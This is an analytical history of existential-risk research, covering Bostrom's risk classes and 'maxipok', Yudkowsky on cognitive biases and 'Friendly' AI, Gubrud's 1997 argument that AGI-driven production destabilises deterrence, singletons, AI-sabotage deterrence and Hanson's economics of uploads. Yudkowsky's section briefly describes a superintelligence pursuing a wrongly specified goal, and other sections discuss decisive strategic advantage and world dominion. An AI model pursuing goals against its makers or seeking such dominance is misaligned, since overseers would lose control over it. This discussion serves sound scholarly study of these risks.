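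Because the classes describe outcomes, they are more useful to a moral philosopher than to an engineer. A programmer who gives a machine the wrong goal has made the same mistake whether the result is a bang or a shriek. The scheme also leads researchers to look for single large causes. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that this is too narrow, because disaster may come from several interacting social and natural processes, many of which would seem unworthy of attention on their own.

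The word "potential" raises another difficulty. By Bostrom's account of a crunch, a peaceful and contented world that never became posthuman would be an existential disaster. Someone who doesn't share his transhumanism has little reason to accept that, even if they agree with him entirely about extinction. The definition in the 2008 volume requires less agreement because it is based on a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life, compared with what would otherwise have been possible.

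### Two hard cases

"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for a risk of very serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom and Ćirković said that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million would, as would $10 trillion of economic damage. They deliberately left the range between these examples vague. Their diagram shows existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. The influenza of 1918–19, which killed at least 20 to 50 million people, belongs only to the broader category because humanity recovered.

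All-out nuclear war is harder to classify. Bostrom and Ćirković cited studies in which a war fought with most of the American and Russian weapons of the time would kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. Those deaths would far exceed the threshold for a global catastrophe, but most of the world's people would survive at first. Whether the war was also an existential catastrophe would depend on how soot in the upper atmosphere affected harvests and whether the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom listed such a war under bangs in 2002 because nobody could rule out that it would wipe out humanity. He excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan because he thought it could not permanently thwart humanity's potential.

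*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys definitions of the term. Some define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, and others as a great loss of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Suppose a war left its survivors with one chance in ten of ever rebuilding. The catastrophe happened on the day of the war under the second kind of definition, but it has not happened yet under the first, because the survivors may still succeed.

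The other hard case is a world dictatorship. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as horrible but endurable. The same regime would be an existential disaster if it used advanced surveillance or mind control to make itself permanent, even if it killed nobody after its first decade. People living under it would be unable to tell whether the disaster was endurable or existential. *Extinction of the human species*, a more recent review, treats extinction separately and notes that existential risk also covers irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios".

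These cases show why the study of existential risk needed several disciplines. An atmospheric scientist can estimate how much soot a disaster would put into the air, but other specialists are needed to study how dictatorships end and what makes a future worth having.

### The argument for priority

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The argument for it is based on multiplying the size of the stakes by the change in probability that an action brings about. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

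Imagine a charity that can pay for one of two programmes. The first is certain to save a million people from a disease. The second will lower the chance of human extinction in the near future by 1 in 100,000. About 6 billion people were alive in 2002, so the average number of living people whom the second programme would save is

6 billion × 1/100,000 = 60,000

and the disease programme is clearly better. Now count people who have not been born. If humanity would otherwise go on to include another 100 trillion people, the second programme is worth

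100 trillion × 1/100,000 = 1 billion

lives, a thousand times as many as the first. The programmes are the same as before. Only the people who count have changed.

Many philosophers would object here that a person who never comes into existence loses nothing, unlike someone who dies in an epidemic. Bostrom and Ćirković conceded that the difference between an existential catastrophe and a lesser one depends "very sensitively" on how much weight to give possible future people. A weaker case for priority avoids this objection by counting only people already alive. Lowering the chance of extinction within a few years by one percentage point would save 60 million of them on average, which would justify a great deal of spending if anyone knew how to do it.

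The calculation also assumes that future lives would be good. Bostrom noted that his definition of a bang implicitly assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. He and Ćirković allowed that some states, such as permanent and extreme slavery, could be worse than death. A long future full of such states would count as a loss in the calculation.

I find it hard to see how anyone could supply the second number.

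With 100 trillion lives at stake, the second programme would match the first if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. No discipline has a method for telling a change that small from no change, or from a small increase. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, though he gave no date. But knowing that the risk is high doesn't help a donor who can't tell whether a given programme lowers it. Some attempts to help could do harm. Bostrom complained that Australian researchers had openly published how they accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the infected mice.

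Bostrom and Ćirković mentioned a more technical problem in a footnote. If the universe is infinite and contains infinite amounts of good and bad, adding any finite number of happy lives leaves the totals unchanged, so the multiplication no longer gives a reason to choose one action over another.

Bostrom did not present maxipok as an absolute principle, and said there were clearly other moral aims. It works best as a reminder to ask, before spending money on a good cause, whether anyone is working on a much larger one.

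### What Bostrom wanted done

Nick Bostrom's first recommendation was research, both on particular risks and on the ethics, methods and politics they share. He remarked that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. He also thought that a million dollars could greatly increase the amount of research, while the same sum spent on world peace would make almost no difference.

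Bostrom began his case for international action with an idea from economics. Safety from extinction is a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it has paid. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others, and most of the people who would benefit can't pay at all because they have not been born. For these reasons, Bostrom wanted an institution through which countries would share the cost. Like Vinge and Drexler, he doubted that national bans would be enough.

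He added that a state or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of killing everybody, and gave nanotechnology as his example. This is the most troubling of his proposals, because a government would have to act on a forecast before anyone had demonstrated the danger, and he had called the subject "necessarily highly speculative".

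A milder proposal was "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as vaccines. In 2002, Bostrom, one of the people most worried about advanced AI, put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help with the other risks, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

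### What psychology was asked to supply

Bostrom looked to psychology for reasons to correct his own estimates. He suspected a "good-story bias". People see many films in which heroes defeat an invasion and almost none in which humanity suddenly dies out, so the first scenario may seem more realistic than it is. But he called research on how people perceive risk "active but rather messy". For example, about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, yet one study, recent at the time, suggested that the public estimates risks of death quite rationally.

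*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) surveys the research on heuristics and biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pioneered. Heuristics are quick methods of judgement that usually work, and biases are the regular errors they produce. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for a volume published in 2008, as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit.

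In one of the experiments, researchers told three groups of people that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drown in uncovered oil ponds each year. They asked each group how large a tax increase it would accept to pay for nets over the ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so the third group offered 10% more than the first for a hundred times as many birds.

Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that this "scope neglect" occurs because people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their feelings about that image determine how much they would pay. Yudkowsky concluded that a death toll of 100 million does not feel ten times as bad as one of 10 million. If so, public concern is a poor guide to which risks are largest. Another possible explanation for the survey results is that people thought of even 200,000 birds as a small fraction of all migrating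 birds, and so saw little difference between the three numbers.

Yudkowsky also described experiments on the "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one, Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. About 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

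The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that reading with a bet for real money. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, and from any given starting roll it is two thirds as likely. Even so, 65 percent of 125 students bet on it, presumably because it contained more green and so looked more like the die.

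Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures.

People arguing about AI often rely on detailed stories to persuade, but a story becomes less likely with each uncertain step it requires. If a story needs seven independent steps and each has a 90 percent chance, the whole has a 48 percent chance. Yudkowsky applied this point to reassuring stories, such as one in which a United Nations commission develops nanotechnology first and keeps it safe for ever. It applies equally to alarming ones. He also observed that extinction could come by any of several routes, and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Seven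 independent dangers of 10 percent each give a 52 percent chance that at least one will occur.

Yudkowsky assured his readers that these results were robust. Since then, psychologists have systematically repeated many well-known experiments, and a good number of the original results have failed to replicate. The conjunction fallacy has replicated, but how often people commit it depends on the wording of the question. Far fewer people make the mistake when the experimenter asks how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. The nearly flat response to the birds is an extreme case of scope neglect. People usually offer somewhat more for a larger benefit, but the increase is far from proportional. In a study of drinking water that Yudkowsky also cited, a risk of death 600 times higher raised the average offer about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

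Psychology could therefore give people reasons to distrust their estimates of catastrophe without giving them better ones. Yudkowsky saw the danger of using it to attack opponents, and advised anyone who suspected an opponent of bias to refute the opponent's factual errors first. He also summarized the research without recruiting a psychologist. His summary was readable and well referenced, but a specialist might have warned readers how much the results vary with the question asked.

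### The 2008 volume

Yudkowsky explained that his other chapter, on AI itself, had been much harder to write. The study of biases was a mature science that he could cite, but almost no technical literature existed on AI as a global catastrophe, so he had to argue from his own analysis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a superintelligence as a powerful optimisation process that can steer the world towards a narrow target, whatever that target is. Its makers could choose a goal that sounds good but turns out to be worthless, which he called philosophical failure, or choose a good goal but fail to build it into the machine, which he called technical failure. He concluded that people must learn to make AI "Friendly", his institute's word for advanced AI designed to be reliably good for people, before they learn to make it superintelligent.

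Writers who borrow from another field hear some technical objections only if specialists read their work. Yudkowsky circulated drafts of both chapters by email in June 2006, and Bill Hibbard, whom he had criticised, wrote back. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that engineers build superintelligent machines to recognise human happiness and make it their goal, which Yudkowsky used as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network.

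The editors did recruit specialists for most other subjects. They conceived the book in 2004, while Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade, was visiting Oxford. In the introduction they wondered whether the book made any more sense than a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They answered that the risks share causes and effects. For example, a large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and dust. The same errors of judgement affect estimates of every risk, and governments with limited money have to compare the risks.

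The book has 22 chapters by 25 contributors and a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. Several contributors worked in more than one field, but the table counts each contributor once, by main training or post.

| Field | Contributors | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, astronomy, climate and earth science | 9 | Fate of the universe, selection effects, supervolcanoes, asteroids, supernovae, climate, particle accelerators, biotechnology |
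| Biology and medicine | 3 | Evolution, pandemics, biotechnology |
| Security and arms control | 3 | Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism |
| Economics | 2 | Social collapse, totalitarianism |
| Systems engineering and insurance | 2 | Methods of analysing and insuring risk |
| Nanotechnology policy | 2 | Molecular nanotechnology |
| Law | 1 | Public policy, including cost-benefit analysis |
| Sociology | 1 | Beliefs about the end of the world |
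| Philosophy | 1 | Introduction, with Ćirković |
| AI | 1 | AI, biases in judgement |

No psychologist contributed to the book, and neither did anyone with a university post in AI. The specialists mostly wrote about dangers they already studied, which is probably why the editors could recruit them. A scholar of nuclear terrorism could write a chapter on it without thinking about superintelligence. The common category put respected scientists in the same book as AI risk without getting them to work on it. Only one self-taught researcher did that work, even though the editors thought AI was arguably the main challenge to humanity's future.

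Seth Baum (2009), a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*. He welcomed it for bringing together research communities that usually study different risks separately. This also exposed their disagreements, such as whether physicists should go ahead with experiments that some people considered dangerous. Baum was glad to see chapters on AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support. He would have liked chapters on biodiversity loss and on methods for collecting expert opinion.

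In July 2008, the month the book appeared, the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference in Oxford on the same subject. The institute invited experts on various global catastrophic risks to discuss the problems and methods they had in common, and hoped to increase academic interest in a neglected area.

Bostrom later cited an informal poll of experts from that year, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. For comparison, he cited the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which had assumed a 0.1 percent chance each year, or about 9 percent over the same period. Neither estimate was based on past cases, because humanity has never died out.

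## Security studies: arms races and the pressure to strike first

The security specialists who contributed to the 2008 volume wrote about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and none of its chapters covered what governments would do if a rival came close to building AGI. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had addressed that question in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto. He argued that advanced AI, with or without molecular nanotechnology, could end the stalemate that had kept the nuclear powers from fighting one another. Each side would gain by arming first, and then by attacking first.

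### A physicist writes about war

In the poster abstract, Gubrud gave the university's physics department as his address. *Mark Gubrud*, a contributor's biography in The New Atlantis, describes him as an experimental physicist by training, and *Mark A. Gubrud* (ASU College of Law, 2013) dates his doctorate to 2010. Neither mentions a degree in security studies. He moved towards that field later, as a postdoctoral researcher in Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and an adjunct in the University of North Carolina's curriculum on peace, war and defence. In 1997 he borrowed his main ideas from strategic stability theory, which analysts had developed during the Cold War to judge whether a nuclear confrontation would stay peaceful.

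Gubrud used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

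The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he was looking for a book title in about 2002, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later, somebody pointed out that Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, the earliest use Goertzel knew of. Goertzel and Gubrud worked fairly near each other in Maryland but had never met.

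### From stalemate to first strike

Gubrud thought American military planners were preparing for the wrong war. They expected a "global peer competitor" to appear between 2005 and 2025, but they based their picture of future battles on the 1991 victory over Iraq, a country with older weapons and no allies. He complained that people who imagine future weapons usually imagine an enemy who doesn't have them.

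Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate between equally matched powers, because neither side could expect a victory worth having if the other could still deliver hundreds of warheads. But the two superpowers took years to reach this stalemate, and Gubrud thought those years were the best guide to what new technology would bring. The first Soviet bomb came thirteen years before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For much of that time, American forces stood ready to launch a massive nuclear strike first if a major war looked inevitable. Long-range missiles then cut the warning time to minutes.

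Gubrud expected automated production to start such a period again. Until then, he argued, human labor had limited arsenals, because workers get tired, make mistakes and resent a futile arms race, however much they fear the enemy. A machine that could replace them would do none of this, and engineers could copy its software without the twenty years it takes to educate a person. Molecular assemblers would speed up production much further. He supposed that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes, and that a country might go from a few assemblers to an arsenal limited only by its supplies of matter and energy in as little as a day.

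Most of the paper is about nanotechnology, but Gubrud held that AI alone could cause nearly all the same problems. A production system that needs no people can, by definition, make more of itself, even if it consists of ordinary factories and grows much more slowly than one built with nanotechnology.

Strategists had distinguished two kinds of instability in a confrontation. In an unstable arms race, a country gains a significant advantage by surging ahead of its rival. In an unstable crisis, a country gains by making the first military move, such as seizing territory or attacking. First-strike instability arises when each side gains by attacking first and so fears waiting. Gubrud argued that self-copying production would virtually guarantee an unstable arms race, and that the resulting arsenals would then make a crisis unstable too.

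He reasoned that each generation of copying a country misses leaves it with roughly half the forces of its rival. As an illustration, suppose that two countries' arsenals double every week and that one country starts five weeks after the other. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Suppose also that each starts with 100 robotic aircraft and has enough raw material for 102,400.

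| Weeks since the leader started | Leader's aircraft | Rival's aircraft | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | 100 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,200 | 32 to 1 |
| 13 | 102,400 | 25,600 | 4 to 1 |
| 15 | 102,400 | 102,400 | None |

The leader runs out of material in week ten, and from then on its advantage halves every week. Gubrud thought that a lead of a few to one might be enough to assure success in a surprise attack. If so, the leader has until about week thirteen to attack before its lead becomes too small. The rival can make the same calculation, so spending even two weeks finding out what the leader intends would be too risky.

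Equal arsenals would not make the two sides safe either. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because they could hide in the ocean and survive to retaliate. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything so large. Opposing machines would fill the oceans and the space around the Earth, mixed together at close range, and an attacker could order all of its machines to fire at the same instant. If beam weapons in orbit were three kilometres from their targets, their beams would arrive in ten microseconds, while a warning to friendly forces 3,000 kilometres away would take a thousand times as long. As more machines were added, the distances would shrink and the advantage of firing first would grow.

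He thought governments would have many reasons to quarrel. He expected automated production to replace much of world trade, which had given countries a common interest in peace. The same technology would open the oceans, Antarctica and space to large-scale mining, and countries had not agreed who owned the resources there.

Gubrud also considered Vinge's singularity, but he was less afraid of machines that surpassed people than of such machines "committed to warfare" on opposite sides. He thought the worst case for an arms race was for assemblers to arrive with or after advanced AI, because the step from breakthrough to full deployment would probably be too quick to control. He preferred assemblers to come early, so that the world would have time to adjust. Bostrom later preferred superintelligence to come first, which makes sense if whoever has it wants to make everybody safer, but Gubrud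 assumed that it would belong to rival armies.

### Testing the premises

The thirty-two-fold gap comes almost entirely from the assumed speed of doubling. If arsenals doubled once a year, a delay of five weeks would leave the slower country only about 7 percent behind, and it could safely spend those weeks on diplomacy. Gubrud's fifteen-minute assembler has never existed, and even highly automated factories still need mines, power stations, chip plants and people to build the next factory. AI could therefore speed up an arms race without making it unstable in his sense, unless it also shortened every slow step in that process.

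Software is a possible exception. Once a country has a program that can plan attacks or break into computers, it can copy it as quickly as it can find machines to run the copies. Gubrud noticed how easy copying would be but was mainly interested in what the copies would manufacture.

Gubrud also needed to show that larger conventional arsenals would matter between countries with nuclear weapons. A lead of thirty-two to one in aircraft gives little advantage if the weaker side can still destroy the stronger side's cities. He described several ways nanotechnology might remove that threat. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population within days and build interceptors in almost any number. Devices as small as insects could enter a rival's missile sites and disable the weapons at a set time.

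But he acknowledged that a country falling behind could respond by hiding its warheads better or building more of them. He estimated that the United States could produce hundreds of thousands with existing technology, and that nanotechnology could raise the number to millions. He wrote that such arsenals "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent" to any adventure likely to provoke their use, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that deterrence "will become obsolete". He made a good case that nobody could be sure of deterrence during a rapid build-up, which is itself alarming, but he did not show that it would fail.

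### An international security system

Gubrud expected readers to dismiss a ban on nanotechnology in weapons as impossible to verify, and he proposed an agreement that would be easier to check. He thought the greatest danger came from the number of arms, so he suggested that countries promise not to mass-produce them or prepare factories to do so, and let treaty partners monitor their territory. He thought the most important new step was a treaty against placing weapons in orbit or aiming them at objects in space from the ground. He also wanted governments to complete nuclear disarmament and to settle who owned the resources of the sea and space before anybody could reach them.

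All of this would be much easier before a confrontation than during one. Unfortunately, as Gubrud pointed out, the public demands arms control only when it fears war, and it fears war least when governments are best able to agree.

He did not expect treaties to be enough while countries kept threatening one another, because a serious crisis would drive them out of any weak agreement. He thought they would eventually need "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". Countries would keep their own laws within their borders but give up the right to defend themselves independently.

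The paper's least developed part is its account of how states would come to disarm. Gubrud showed why states would be safer if they all gave up independent armies, but each would have to be willing to disarm first or trust the others to disarm at the same time. His own account of the arms race explains why they might not, since a country that secretly kept its factories ready would have a head start.

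### Could the first power win outright?

Gubrud wrote about rivals of roughly equal strength. If the first country to master the new technology could defeat everyone else at once, there would be no long confrontation to stabilise. Subscribers to the Extropians list had argued about this possibility in August 1997, a few months before the conference.

In a discussion of nanotechnology on the Extropians list, Bostrom objected to another subscriber's prediction because it seemed to assume that the first "nanopower" would not gain "world dominion", which he found very dubious. Mark Grant replied with two invented messages to the list, one from 1937 in which someone made Bostrom's remark about nuclear weapons, and one from 1337 in which someone made it about gunpowder. Grant wrote that people had feared this about new weapons throughout history, but that a balance of power had soon emerged each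 time because several groups could develop the same technology. He added that the present might differ in that one group could already be strong enough to stop the others' research.

Two days later Yudkowsky, still a teenager, defended Bostrom's side of the argument. He argued that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could subdue an enemy within days. Nuclear weapons had also made this possible, he added, "but we didn't" do it. If nobody won and there were three or four nanotechnology powers, he thought the world would be about as stable as it already was, adjusted for the chance that a first strike would succeed. With more than a hundred, it would be as if every country had a nuclear arsenal, and "We'd be doomed."

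Grant's examples are weaker than they look. Gunpowder didn't give any society control of the whole world, but it gave some societies power over others for centuries. In lecture slides on technology and the international system, Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on arms control, listed colonialism and victories over societies without firearms among the results of the gunpowder revolution (Altmann 2013). The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and didn't conquer the Soviet Union, perhaps because it had too few bombs to do so or because it chose not to. Neither reason would necessarily apply to the next monopoly.

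Gubrud thought it "unlikely that any nation will ever gain such a decisive lead". Universities and companies around the world were working towards assemblers, and being early would be very expensive, so even an all-out national effort might gain only a few years, while rivals hurried to catch up. He also doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, or that a democracy would attack a big country that had not provoked it.

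Government spending on nanotechnology only partly suggests a race between equals. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control*, reported that governments in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the rest of the world each spent $700–800 million on it in 2003. He estimated, however, that the United States outspent everyone else on military nanotechnology by a factor of four to ten.

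Gubrud's doubt that there would be a lasting winner is also hard to reconcile with his arithmetic. If an arsenal can reach its limit within days, a lead of a few years is enormous. He acknowledged that a country sufficiently far ahead could probably disarm all its rivals, "perhaps with few casualties". His case therefore depends on what leaders would be willing to do in those years, which is a question for historians and political scientists, and nobody in the debate had consulted any. But Gubrud did not need to be certain, because he argued that even if no country could ever get so far ahead, the fear that one might would be the most compelling reason for the others to race.

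### One power at the top

Such a victory would create what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with one agency in charge. That agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy, and to control the main features of its territory. Both a democratic world government and a dictatorship that conquered the world would qualify. A singleton need not manage everyday life, just as a national government need not run every town.

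A singleton has no rival to race against, so the pressure to strike first disappears. Good had wanted a single machine under United Nations control for much the same reason. But nobody outside the singleton could correct its mistakes, and if it began with one government conquering another, the world would be left with whatever values the winner held.

Gubrud feared a global tyranny, and he presented his single regime as one that countries would build by agreement. Whether it would be a singleton depends on whether members could leave. If a large country could withdraw during a crisis and restart its factories, the arms race would return, but if the regime could stop it, the regime would have the supreme power that Gubrud hoped to avoid, at least over weapons. He never said whether he wanted members to be able to leave. An agency that could inspect and destroy arsenals but do nothing else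 might be the best compromise, though its members would have to find a way to keep it from gaining other powers.

### What security specialists took from the argument

The American military had some contact with these ideas before Gubrud's paper. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke at the previous Foresight conference on the subject, in 1995. He thought military uses of molecular manufacturing could change the balance of power more than nuclear weapons could, and he worried about "five smart guys from Somalia" who might see an opportunity to turn the world upside down.

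Jeremiah's remarks appear in *Small Security*, a paper by Petersen and Egan that the US military's National Defense University published in March 2002. Petersen and Egan also quoted Gubrud at length, including his claims that deterrence would become obsolete and that the world needed a single regime. They stressed that he was not calling for a world government, and suggested that the alliances the United States was forming against terrorism after September 11 already amounted to an international security system. Their views did not represent Defense Department policy.

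Petersen and Egan quoted Gubrud's conclusions but were more interested in terrorists than in equal powers. They compared nanotechnology with terrorism because both could give small groups cheap and widely available means of attack. An alliance against terrorists does little to address Gubrud's concern that its strongest members might come to fear one another. Petersen and Egan also suggested that tiny machines might enter people's bodies, read their DNA and kill those with a chosen code. Gubrud had called a germ of that kind a frequent flight of fancy, and thought it useless against an enemy whose war machine didn't depend on people. On AI, Petersen and Egan mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would become more intelligent than humans in about 2029, but did not connect it with Gubrud's fully automated war machine.

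A few months later, Sean Howard's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* (2002), published in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, proposed an "inner space" treaty modelled on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit. Howard feared that someone would release self-copying devices that destroyed living things from within, whether by accident, as an act of terror or in open war. He cited Drexler and Kurzweil, but not Gubrud. He relied most on Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in 2000 that people should give up research on the most dangerous technologies.

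Howard sketched two treaties and insisted that governments would have to choose between them. One would allow nanotechnology only for peaceful purposes, while the other would ban it altogether and leave the world of atoms and molecules as a natural "wilderness". He expected governments to prefer the first because so much money was at stake, though he saw that inspectors would have trouble telling defensive work from offensive work, or examining companies without exposing their secrets. He wanted diplomats to start talking at once, and noted that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had listed new weapons of mass destruction as a possible topic since 1978.

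Altmann found Howard's proposed ban on entering "inner space" "not very convincing". The problem seems to be the comparison with outer space. Countries can monitor what goes into orbit because it has to leave from a launch site, but every laboratory and factory works with atoms and molecules, so countries would have no comparable place to monitor a ban on entering "inner space". Howard offered even less on AI, which he discussed mainly through Joy's warnings about robotics.

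Forum on Physics & Society, a publication of the American Physical Society, describes Altmann as a physicist by training and an arms control expert. Gubrud later made the same move from physics to arms control. Altmann cited Gubrud's 1997 paper as the fullest discussion of arms control for molecular nanotechnology. *Anticipating military nanotechnology* (Altmann and Gubrud, 2004) considered weapons such as small self-guided missiles and flying miniature robots. In the summary of a lecture, Altmann repeated Gubrud's core argument, warning that universal assemblers would bring a race in autonomous military production and pressure for pre-emptive attack.

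In his 2005 report, however, he set molecular nanotechnology aside for lack of space. He thought it should be taken seriously, since nobody had shown that it broke the laws of nature, but that any discussion of it was bound to be more speculative. He concentrated on weapons that might arrive within ten or twenty years, and judged them by whether they would undermine treaties and the laws of war, make the military situation less stable, or endanger people and society in peacetime.

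Part of Gubrud's theory still held without the self-copying machines. Altmann imagined armed robots from two countries facing each other at close range. They would have to react very quickly, so each side would be under strong pressure to attack first, and one side's machines might mistake a harmless movement or a technical fault for the start of an attack. Miniature robots would be worse, because a country could send them into its rival's territory in peacetime, and it would be extremely hard for anyone who found them to tell whether they were meant for spying or attack.

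Altmann also proposed remedies more specific than a global regime. He wanted to ban armed vehicles without crews, except single-use weapons such as cruise missiles. He chose "without crew" rather than "autonomous" because an army could buy remotely controlled vehicles and secretly make them autonomous later. Inspectors can see whether a vehicle has a gun and whether it has room for a driver. If governments refused such a ban, he wanted a human to make every decision to fire. He admitted that nobody could verify this in advance, since an army could easily change the software. Like most of the laws of war, the rule would have to serve as a standard for judging conduct afterwards.

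In his report, Altmann treated AI mostly as a component of weapons. He expected more capable programs to help manage battles, and warned that relying on them might make countries slide into war faster. He thought machines would not reliably recognise a soldier trying to surrender for at least a decade, and said AI might advance only slowly, as it had in the past. In one passage he reported the view that molecular nanotechnology would lead to AI that surpassed people and sped up all other technology, but he did not assess how that would affect stability.

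So the specialists took up Gubrud's work as a contribution on nanotechnology and made little use of his claim that AI could produce the same dilemma if assemblers proved unworkable. This was reasonable in 2002, because the US government had started a large nanotechnology programme two years earlier, while AI had a long record of disappointment. But it tied the argument to a technology that was never developed. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, a later study of the technology's strategic effects, Kosal noted that the predicted class of weapons that would transform geopolitics "remains to be realized".

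### Deterrence by sabotage

Security writers have since returned to the problem, focusing on AI. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like Gubrud, they expected governments to fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead, but unlike him, they thought deterrence could still work. A country that tried to gain dominance through AI would know that its rivals could sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

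The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation hopes never to carry it out, and can wait until the other side has attacked. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so a government unsure how close its rival is has a reason to act early. The rival, expecting this, has a reason to hide its work or finish it sooner. Gubrud described the same pressures in 1997, but for arsenals rather than research projects. The difficulty Altmann identified with robot weapons also applies, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the software inside can do.

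## Economics: growth, wages and the cost of catastrophe

Gubrud assumed that machines would one day replace the people in weapons factories, and asked what armies would do next. Robin Hanson asked what would happen to wages and world economic growth if machines replaced people in ordinary jobs too. His training in economics equipped him to work this out, though he hadn't studied it for that purpose.

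On his web page in the late 1990s, Hanson wrote that his hobby for many years had been inventing new institutions, for everything from health care to dividing chores. He thought his best invention was a market for betting on scientific questions. But "without contacts or credentials, I wasn't getting very far", so he went back to university, at great personal expense, to get them. According to a later biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, he had already spent nine years as a research programmer and taken master's degrees in physics and philosophy. His doctorate at Caltech covered the design of institutions and formal political theory. The people worried about advanced AI gained an economist because one of their generalists had retrained for a reason other than AI.

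### Workers who can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that computers would match the brain's power before anyone learned to program human-level intelligence. After years in AI, he thought programming it might be one of the hardest design tasks people face. Engineers might therefore make uploads, which are software copies of human brains, first, just as programmers can move software to a new kind of machine without understanding how it works.

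An upload could do a job and also copy itself. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer. A lender offers to finance a new brain and body for a copy of her, and the copy would repay the loan from its wages. The lawyer is indifferent to having copies, so she agrees as long as the copy's life would be worth living.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a copy of one costs $15,000 a year in power, upkeep and loan repayments, and the copy would think life worth living with another $5,000 to spend. Copies are well worth making at a wage of $100,000, but they all compete for the same work, so copying continues until the wage falls to about $20,000. Human lawyers who can't live on that have to find other jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than ever.

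Wages would fall even if only a few uploads were willing to copy themselves, provided there were too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Lenders would look for capable people who were content to work hard for little, and after many rounds of copying most uploads would share those people's values. Hanson thought that if scanning a brain stayed expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

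Hanson did not consider this a disaster. Total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. As the economist Bryan Caplan summarized Hanson's view in *What the Future Holds*, humans would live well above subsistence, while intelligent machines would vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to subsist. Anyone whose only asset was the ability to work would need help. Hanson suggested taxing the uploads to pay for it, but noted the awkward result that, if every copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

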